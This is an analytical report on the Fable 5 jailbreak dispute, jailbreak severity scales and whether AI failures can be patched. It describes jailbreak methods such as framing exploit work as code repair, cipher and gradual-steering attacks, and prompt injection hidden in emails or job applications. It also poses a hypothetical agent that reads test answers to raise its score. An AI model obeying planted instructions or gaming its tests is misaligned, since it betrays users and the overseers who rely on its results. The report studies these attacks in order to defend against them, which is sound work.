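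Anthropic's own warnings support the government's argument. The company had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and the safeguards were what made Fable fit for general release. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this reasoning, a hole in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposed the suspension, makes a version of this argument in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, where he says that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry that it got out.

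Some officials went further and told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". The officials offered no public evidence for either claim.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that assesses models.

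The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the severity of the order is a poor guide to how dangerous officials thought the bypass was.

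### The security researchers' case

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the code Amazon used contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, so in her view a model that helps with this is doing its most valuable security work. She called the behaviour "not a guardrail bypass" and argued that no developer could remove it without making the model worse at defence.

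Moussouris had seen export rules restrict defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. She was part of the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which asked Lutnick to lift the controls. The letter argues that a model can't write secure code unless it can recognise insecure code, and that several other models could do what Fable had done. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report,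 so their signatures are weak evidence of what Amazon found, though they are good evidence of what defenders need from a model.

In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026), Stamos said the White House seemed alarmed that Fable could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw. Attackers can build on a proof of concept, and defenders use it to work out how to protect their systems. Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

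Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Moussouris therefore has a good argument that defenders gain more than attackers, but not that attackers gain nothing.

She also told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is true of a programming assistant, whose job includes repairing code, but it is harder to say of Fable's safeguards, which had just stopped the model from reviewing the same kind of code.

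### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's explanation falls between the other two. Anthropic accepts that the technique got past a safeguard, but says the safeguard was deliberately blocking mostly harmless work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra blocking a "safety margin".

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (clearly safe) to 1 (clearly harmful), and requests scoring above h are dangerous. The developer blocks everything above a lower threshold, t, which leaves a margin of h − t. A jailbreak disguises a request and lowers its score by d. Requests that would normally score up to t + d then get through, but dangerous ones get through only if d is greater than h − t.

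For example, suppose danger begins at a score of 0.8 and a disguise lowers a request's score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the disguise lets through requests that should score up to 0.5, which are still harmless. With a threshold of 0.7, it lets through requests that should score up to 0.9, including dangerous ones. But the lower threshold also makes the classifier block every undisguised request that scores between 0.3 and 0.8, though these are harmless. Anthropic made the margin between the threshold and the start of danger much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. According to the open letter, security professionals joked about the strict safeguards on launch day.

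Anthropic divides jailbreaks according to how far they get:

- A *minor* jailbreak reaches tasks inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the core harmful behaviour that the classifiers exist to stop.
- A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can't do much else with them.
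- A *universal* jailbreak, the kind that Anthropic's 2025 bounty rewarded, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

Anthropic classified Amazon's technique as minor, but its own examples make this less clear-cut. It lists finding vulnerabilities as an ambiguous request, which its classifiers block because the person asking might be an attacker or a defender. Fable found vulnerabilities during Amazon's tests, so the technique may have gone beyond the margin while still fitting the definition of a minor jailbreak.

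Anthropic also changed how it used the word "jailbreak". Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Responding later to a different claim about Fable, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance, a definition that excludes minor bypasses.

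Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing new from the results in Amazon's report.

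The comparison is less informative about what else the technique could have unlocked. An exam on which the weakest student gets full marks is too easy to show how much the best student knows. Amazon's examples were also too easy to show whether the bypass gave access to abilities that only a Mythos-class model has.

### Who had a stake in the answer

Almost everyone who described the report had an interest in how others judged it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just lost its best product. It chose Moussouris to read the report, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her. Amazon hadn't published the report, so other specialists couldn't check her description or Anthropic's.

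Herrera and Nolan put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $13 billion or more, so Amazon is unlikely to have wanted to damage the company. But Amazon also sells cloud services to the government, which gave it a reason to help when officials asked about security.

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration regarded Moussouris, the expert Anthropic had enlisted, as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on what Fable did with the code. The fact that Anthropic chose her is a better reason for caution about her account, but she made specific claims that Amazon or the government could have contradicted by releasing the report.

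### Did an attacker gain anything?

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the reported finding as a way to get "dual-use cyber capabilities that the model is not supposed to provide". Under a policy test, that is a failure because a user got the model to do something the developer had decided it shouldn't. Under a security test, it is a failure only if an attacker can now do something that was previously out of reach, and on the published evidence Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing new.

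Security researchers defended a safeguard that Amazon had got past, which partly reversed the professions' usual positions. The researchers were still fairly consistent about what counts as a vulnerability, because the CVE rules don't count imperfect detection as one. Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't make Fable fully resistant to jailbreaks.

An official can apply the policy test quickly, without first finding out what an attacker could do with the answer. But the test penalises caution, because other models that did the same work without any bypass had no safeguard for Amazon to get past. A developer could reduce its failures under this test by shrinking the safety margin, which would make dangerous jailbreaks easier. If the penalty is a recall, hardly any model could stay on sale. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions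 Remain*, says that a model nobody can jailbreak is an unattainable standard.

As in the bear argument, a harmless bypass may still be evidence that the rest of the safeguard is weak. The strength of this evidence depends on how often testers would find such a bypass even in a good safeguard. By Bayes' rule, finding a minor bypass multiplies the odds that the core protections are weak by P(bypass found | weak core)/P(bypass found | strong core). If skilled testers almost always find one in either case, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds barely change. Anthropic expected many minor jailbreaks, so one more was little reason to think that the core protections had failed. A bypass that reached core harmful behaviour would have been much stronger evidence, because it should be rare when the core protections are strong.

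### An experiment that could decide

Mowshowitz proposed a direct test using real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that weaker models couldn't. People who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models.

Adding a group with unrestricted Mythos 5 would show how much of the gap between the best weaker model and Mythos the bypass had closed. If F, W and M are the success rates with Fable, the best weaker model and Mythos, the share is (F − W)/(M − W). A result near 0 would support Moussouris and Anthropic, and a result near 1 would support the officials who said that the bypass had given access to Mythos's full abilities. Because one success could be luck, the researchers would have to repeat the test on many flaws. They would also have to warn the software's owners first.

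The government may already hold some of the evidence. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asks whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard. The answers would show whether officials had applied a security test at all.

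For now the evidence favours Anthropic's reading over the other two. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a bypass that unlocked everything they were meant to block. Moussouris was probably right about the danger but went too far in denying a bypass, since Fable did work its safeguards were supposed to stop. Anthropic also acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, and began drafting the CJS scale with Amazon and other companies.

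## How each side scores severity

Software security has a common standard for scoring severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cited when it called for a way to grade jailbreaks. Trust and safety teams instead assess how bad a harm is and how often it happens. The same event can score near the maximum by one method and zero by another.

### CVSS and the Copilot leak

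In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. The security firm Aim Labs had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* explains that text from an outsider could make the model retrieve and leak confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. EchoLeak is a real counterpart of *Leaked files*.

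CVSS starts with a base score, which FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, says covers the qualities of a vulnerability that are "constant over time and across user environments". Under version 3.1, an analyst chooses a value from a short list for each of eight features. Four describe the attack: where the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether another person has to do something (UI). Three describe the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last, scope (S), records whether the damage reaches beyond the flawed component.

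Each value has a fixed weight. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page from the US standards agency, gives the arithmetic:

- Combined damage: D = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)
- Impact: 6.42D if the scope is unchanged, or 7.52(D − 0.029) − 3.25(D − 0.02)¹⁵ if it has changed
- Exploitability: 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score: impact + exploitability if the scope is unchanged, or 1.08 times that sum if it has changed, with a maximum of 10 and any fraction rounded up to the next tenth. If the impact is 0 or less, the score is 0.

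In the public record that GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft rated EchoLeak as exploitable over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by the victim. It rated the effects as reaching beyond the flawed component, with high impact on confidentiality, low impact on integrity and none on availability.

The four attack weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of about 3.89. High damage has a weight of 0.56 and low damage 0.22, so D = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1, or about 0.657. That gives an impact of about 4.72. Adding exploitability and impact and multiplying by 1.08 gives just under 9.3, which is rounded up to a score of 9.3 and rated critical.

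NIST's own analysts scored the same flaw 7.5, which is only "high", because they saw no damage to integrity and no change of scope. Scope accounts for most of the gap, since changing that value alone would raise NIST's score to 8.6. The scope value depends on whether the leaked documents belong to the same system as the assistant that read them, and it isn't obvious where the system ends when an assistant has access to everyone's mail.

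Nobody can settle such a disagreement by checking the scores against reality, because CVSS's maintainers had no ground truth for their measurements and based the equations on expert opinion (NIST, 2022). Independent second scores may also become rarer. Cimpanu reports in *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs* (2026) that NIST will no longer add details to most entries in its vulnerability database, which would leave many with only the vendor's score.

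A base score also can't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, so the EchoLeak record covers that separately. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, noted no exploitation in June 2025, and in November 2026 EPSS, a forecasting system, put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 7%. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that teams who choose what to fix by CVSS severity alone do no better than if they chose randomly. It adds that CISA has stopped using CVSS to set federal agencies' repair deadlines.

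### Why the distressed user scores zero

In *Distressed user*, nobody reads restricted data, tampers with a system or takes one offline, so C, I and A are all 0. Then D = 1 − 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, so the impact and the score are both 0, whatever the exploitability. The score would be 0 even if the person had died. In practice an analyst wouldn't start the calculation, because the chatbot has no vulnerability to rate.

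CVSS has added limited support for physical safety. Version 3.1 let industries such as carmaking and healthcare add their own metrics alongside the official ones, according to Help Net Security's *CVSS 3.1*. Version 4.0 includes an optional safety metric, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* places it in a supplemental group that does not affect the final score.

An organisation that adapts a version 4.0 score to its own circumstances can also record that damage to the integrity or availability of another system could injure people. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* shows that this puts the vulnerability in the highest of three levels for effects on other systems. A hospital could use this option for a flaw that lets an intruder change the dose from an infusion pump. It wouldn't help with *Distressed user*, where there is no intruder and every system works. Version 4.0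 is also still less common than 3.x, which *CoSA* (2026) describes as the most prevalent version in databases and industry practice. The EchoLeak record has no 4.0 score.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is adapting CVSS to AI agents. Version 0.8 of *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a March 2026 draft, adds "amplification factors" to a CVSS 4.0 score, including how independently the agent acts and what tools it can use. Planted text that hijacks an agent with access to a payment system would therefore score higher than the same text in a chatbot that can only reply.

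Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* lists manipulation of an agent's goals and interactions between agents among the risks that the project adds. OWASP wants organisations to use the scores to decide whether to keep an agent, limit its features or switch it off. That is an improvement for *Leaked files*. But the method builds on a CVSS score, so someone first has to describe the failure as a vulnerability.

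### How bad a harm is, and how often it happens

Trust and safety researchers judge severity by what happens to people. Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) built a severity framework from interviews and card-sorting exercises with 52 participants. It distinguishes physical, emotional, relational and financial harm, and lists features that make a harm worse, such as scale, urgency and the vulnerability of the person affected. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) notes that this approach rests on users' perception of harm, not on observable features of the content. The same sentence can therefore be trivial for one reader and dangerous for another, whereas a CVSS base score is supposed to be the same for every user.

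Reviewers need something easier to apply, so researchers also write graded classes for particular subjects. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) sorts posts into five classes, from illegal content to content unrelated to suicide. The class for harmful content covers posts that are less serious than the illegal ones but clearly cause suicide or self-harm. Reviewers see the earlier posts in a conversation as well as the one they are judging, as they would have to in *Distressed user*.

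A team then has to estimate frequency. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, out of some 800 million users. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained such signs, explicit or implicit. Both figures are correct, but the first sounds three times as bad, so a reader needs to know whether a rate counts users or messages.

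The 1.2 million is the number of people in distress, not the number the chatbot failed. The number of failures is the number of people at risk multiplied by the share whom the chatbot makes worse. If that share were 0.1%, ChatGPT would have harmed 1,200 people a week, and if it were 1%, 12,000. OpenAI reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. But it had chosen difficult conversations for the test, so multiplying 1.2 million by the remaining 9% would not give a valid estimate of failures.

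To compare different harms, the team also needs to weight them by severity. Suppose a chatbot insults users in 50,000 conversations a week and encourages self-harm in 100. If each harm's total is its severity multiplied by its count, encouraging self-harm is the bigger problem only if one case is more than 500 times as bad as an insult. Most people would probably say it is, but they would find it much harder to compare 100 cases of encouraging self-harm with 5,000 of helping a fraudster. Nearly all the disagreement is about the weights. A team can avoid some of it by dealing with the worst kind of harm first, regardless of how often it occurs. This is sensible for self-harm but can leave a common, moderate harm unaddressed indefinitely.

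The same approach works less well when someone is trying to get past the safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request and the model's response separately, then using both scores to judge a finding's severity. It also counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, which CVSS has no way to record.

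On 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) violated the policy 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. Because all the prompts were about misuse, these rates don't show how often real users get help with cyber misuse.

### The draft scale for jailbreaks

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grew out of the Fable 5 dispute, starts from what an attacker gains. The outline that Anthropic published on 30 June had only four criteria. The July draft added five levels and rules for combining the scores. Anthropic describes the axes roughly as follows:

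| Axis | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
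| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain, which Anthropic also calls uplift, concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could need a very clever prompt and still produce output that only a beginner would find useful. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because picking out the few good answers takes the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

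The scorer looks at capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes and converts the total into a level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Scorers can raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because the developer has no prospect of a fix, because the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another open finding, or because the model has produced a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks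 is CJS-4, while a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging tool widely used in Java programs. It became public in December 2021, and NIST gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different dates and getting it to find this flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

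Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10, and a company that never installed the patch is in as much danger as ever. This is consistent with its CJS rating, because CVSS rates the vulnerability in Log4j and CJS rates how much a jailbroken model helps someone find it.

One good reason to let the rating fall is that blocking a jailbreak does little to stop an attacker who can get the same result from a free tool. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A fixed list of dangerous tasks would soon be out of date. By the same reasoning, the technique that led to Fable's suspension would probably have been rated CJS-0, since weaker models reproduced everything in Amazon's report.

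A moving baseline gives developers no reason to be the first to block an ability that other models already offer. If ten companies' models will find a certain kind of flaw for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that makes an eleventh model do it scores zero. So would a bypass of any safeguard that one of the ten later added, even though attackers would lose the ability if all eleven models blocked it. One company's careless release can also lower the rating of another company's jailbreak from serious to informational.

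Adding the axis scores can also rank one technique above another that many people would worry about more. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a public prompt that gives novices slight help with all sorts of attacks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that lets experts break into one critical piece of software could score 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6. Anthropic's rule about raising the level allows for such cases, but then the rating depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. Publishing a confidential technique also raises its score, because it increases discoverability.

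### Who should do the scoring

Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects that the companies selling the models are writing the scale for rating their own failures, as some software makers do with vulnerabilities. It also objects that the scale leaves out where the model is deployed. A jailbroken customer service bot and a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers present very different risks, even if the prompt is identical. The article recommends that OWASP's project take over the work. Its author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, so the recommendation isn't disinterested, but the point about deployment is still right.

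CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by a Washington think tank four days before Anthropic's outline, would make the government responsible for scoring severity. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it on four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Measuring depth partly addresses the complaint about deployment, because a technique that keeps working through a long task can do more damage with an agent's tools. The officials running the tests would also have no model to sell, though the Fable dispute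 suggests they may have other interests.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are helping to draft the CJS scale, though that doesn't mean they have adopted it. Anthropic proposes to use it to decide how fast to respond to new jailbreaks, but still describes it as an early draft. Other researchers have written their own scales. *CyberDualEval* (2026) rates a model's output on four levels by what it enables and how much work remains before an attacker can do harm. The lowest level covers output that shows a bug exists, for example by crashing a program, but that only an expert exploit developer could turn into an attack. Because this scale measures the remaining work and not the advantage over other tools, its rating of the Log4Shell output wouldn't fall just because scanners had caught up.

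*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers eleven kinds of hazard and judges replies on "legitimization" and "enablement". The names suggest that legitimization means making a harmful act seem acceptable and enablement means helping someone carry it out. CJS has no equivalent of legitimization, which would presumably matter most when a chatbot encourages self-harm without giving instructions.

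### Four cases, three kinds of score

The table applies the three methods to the four cases. The CVSS figures are illustrative, because the cases leave some details open.

| Case | CVSS 3.1 | Severity and frequency | CJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leaked files* | 8.2 to 9.3 | Depends on what the documents reveal about people, and how often it happens | Outside the scale, since nobody jailbroke the model |
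| *Dangerous answer* | 0, or 5.3 if the safeguard's integrity counts | Rare, but possibly very severe | CJS-0 to CJS-4 for a cyber-attack, no rating for other attacks |
| *Distressed user* | 0 | Among the most severe | Outside the scale |
| *Cheating agent* | 0, or about 3.3 if the agent opened a protected file | Low, since nobody was hurt | Outside the scale |

The range for *Leaked files* starts from Microsoft's values for EchoLeak. An analyst who treats the employee's request for a summary as necessary help from the victim would lower the score from 9.3 to 8.2, and the rating from critical to high, even though the harm is the same.

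An analyst who sees no damage to the developer's systems would score *Dangerous answer* 0. One who agrees with Qi and colleagues that a safeguard can lose its integrity might record low damage to integrity, set the scope to "unchanged", and otherwise keep EchoLeak's values for the attack. That gives 6.42 × 0.22 + 3.89, or 5.3. The score would be the same whether the user wanted to deface a school's website or shut down a hospital, because CVSS measures damage to the system with the flaw, and the victim here is somewhere else. CJS handles this difference much better for attacks on computers, but a jailbreak that unlocked help with a biological weapon would need a separate scale.

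An average over many conversations has the opposite weakness. It works well for *Distressed user*, because similar people use the chatbot every week, but poorly for a catastrophe that has never occurred. Severity multiplied by an observed frequency of zero is zero, however large the severity.

None of these scoring methods fits *Cheating agent*. Its CVSS score is 3.3 if we assume that the agent had an ordinary account on the company's machine and read a file of test answers it shouldn't have seen, with low damage to confidentiality. But two very different agents could open that same file. One misread an ambiguous instruction and would stop if someone corrected it. The other breaks any rule that keeps it from a higher score, and the company plans to let it run the payroll next month. Both would get the same CVSS score, and the same rating from a reviewer who counts harm so far. CJS applies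 only when an attacker gains something, which happens in neither case.

To tell the two agents apart, a scorer would have to estimate how likely each is to cheat on tasks it hasn't done yet, and how much damage it could do there. Tests can help estimate the likelihood of cheating, provided the agent doesn't behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The potential damage changes whenever the company gives the agent a password to another system. In their reports on misalignment risk, developers attempt this kind of judgement for whole models, mostly in prose, and a single act of cheating is only one piece of evidence for it.

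## Whether AI failures can be patched

A severity score helps a company decide which problems to fix first, but only if the company has a way to fix them. In ordinary software, the fix is usually a patch. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting a visitor's input into a command in SQL, a language for controlling databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name may be able to make the database return every customer's record. Attackers have used this trick, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years.

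To patch the website, a programmer finds the line that builds the command and replaces it with a parameterised query. This sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can't run the text as part of the command. The programmer then repeats the attack to check that it fails, and publishes an update for everyone else who runs the software.

Google has automated much of the work of patching software vulnerabilities. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe an AI agent called CodeMender that traces a vulnerability to its root cause, writes a patch and has other agents check it before a person approves it. In the same announcement, they say that harmful content from Google's own models calls for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

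### What a model has instead of a faulty line

A model's bad answer comes from its billions of weights, not from a particular line of code, and developers usually can't tell which weights are responsible. Further training adjusts many weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so fixing one behaviour can disturb another.

Testing the fix is harder too, because a model can reply differently to the same prompt. An attack that works 1% of the time will probably succeed at least once in 300 attempts, so a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01%, the tester needs about 30,000. The result applies only to the kind of prompt that the tester used.

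Distributing the fix can be easier for an AI model than for ordinary software. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, which avoids Culp's problem of users who never install patches. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded the faulty version can keep using it.

Developers have several kinds of fix to choose from, and most of them leave the weights alone:

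| Fix | Main cost | What it may break | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Examples to train it, and extra computing for each request | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Try the attack and variants of it, and count the harmless requests it blocks |
| Changed system prompt | Very little, and it can take effect within hours | The model's manner in unrelated conversations | Rerun the conversations that failed, along with ordinary ones |
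| Further training | Computing, staff time and a new round of tests | Other abilities and habits | Test situations unlike the training examples |
| Rollback | The improvements in the newer version | Products that rely on those improvements | Compare the model with records of the older version |
| Limits on an agent | Convenience, and more approvals by people | Legitimate tasks that need the lost permission | Attempt the forbidden action, which should fail whatever the model does |

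OpenAI used two of these fixes on the GPT-4o update that flattered users, first changing the system prompt and then rolling the model back. A rollback is quick and fairly predictable, but it restores the older version's faults. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post that its author admits to writing "furiously" in an afternoon, claims that GPT-4o kept encouraging delusions and suicides after the rollback. If that is right, a rollback would not have been enough to protect the person in *Distressed user*.

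### Why prompt injection may never go away

Limits on agents matter most for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warned security professionals that the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection is misleading. A database handles commands and stored text differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text it has received. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications and one applicant has hidden an instruction to approve him in his application, the model receives both instructions in the same form.

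Developers can train a model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, mark the application as outside material, or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks harder, but the model still doesn't inherently distinguish the recruiter's instructions from text in the application. An attacker can also reword an instruction in endless ways to avoid a filter. For these reasons, David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like parameterised queries, which can eliminate SQL injection.

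The NCSC article compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Since developers can't rely on the model to resist, they should limit what it can do when someone tricks it. The article recommends that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

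Under this rule, the assistant in *Leaked files* could no longer send private documents once it opened a stranger's email, even if the hidden text still confused it. It would also need the employee's approval to send a brochure to a real customer who asked for one. Where a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

The argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. But companies have good reason not to wait for one. SQL injection had a complete fix, yet attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the technique was first described, and became rare only after years of breaches led to better defaults.

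### What the Fable 5 classifier fixed

Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier to block Amazon's way around Fable 5's safeguards, whether or not that bypass was a real failure. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

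Moussouris had predicted that drawback during the suspension, when she wrote for Luta Security that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". After Fable returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier was holding defenders back because it interfered with the routine coding and debugging they do every day. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they are limited to what Fable's classifiers allow.

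She was right that the fix would burden defenders, as Anthropic acknowledges. Neither side said how many more harmless requests it would affect, so it is hard to judge how serious the burden is. Her claim that nobody could fix the behaviour is true in the sense that the model behind the classifier can still find and repair flaws, even though Anthropic blocked a particular way of getting Fable to do so. The 99% figure doesn't show how often the classifier would stop someone who asked for the same work in a different way.

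Fable's original classifiers had already caused trouble for legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model in June because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

A developer can also loosen a classifier that blocks too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed from prohibited biology, with advice from internal and external experts. They used the new rules to produce training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that it let more harmless work through while still generally catching harmful content. This is close to revising a program and rerunning its tests. The main difference is that the classifier learns the rules from examples,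 so the staff had to check whether it had learned them correctly.

### Blocking a whole class of jailbreaks

Google doubts that jailbreaks have quick fixes and says such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote this view in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* and reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both work on AI safety, and Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

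Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested methods of this kind on six types of jailbreak, including requests written in a cipher and conversations steered gradually towards a forbidden subject. The defenders saw as few as one successful example of each type. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each type, then trained a classifier to screen users' messages, using the imitations and some harmless requests.

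After Peng and colleagues trained the classifier, new attacks of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks using variants it hadn't seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The system refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues also tried adding a protective instruction to each user's message, which is similar to changing the system prompt, but this reduced successful attacks less than training the classifier did.

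If attempts are independent, an attacker whose success rate falls to a fifteenth of what it was needs about 15 times as many attempts. That would probably discourage a casual user, but it would be a smaller obstacle for a program that can send thousands of messages, unless the company noticed the failed attempts and closed the account.

The experiment is good evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim as it applies to jailbreaks with a recognisable form. A message in Morse code looks odd whatever the request is. But Amazon's technique started with "fix this code", a request programmers make routinely. A classifier would have to infer the purpose of the request to tell an attacker from a defender, and it would inevitably block some defenders. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary chatbot conversations, so their low figure may not apply to security work.

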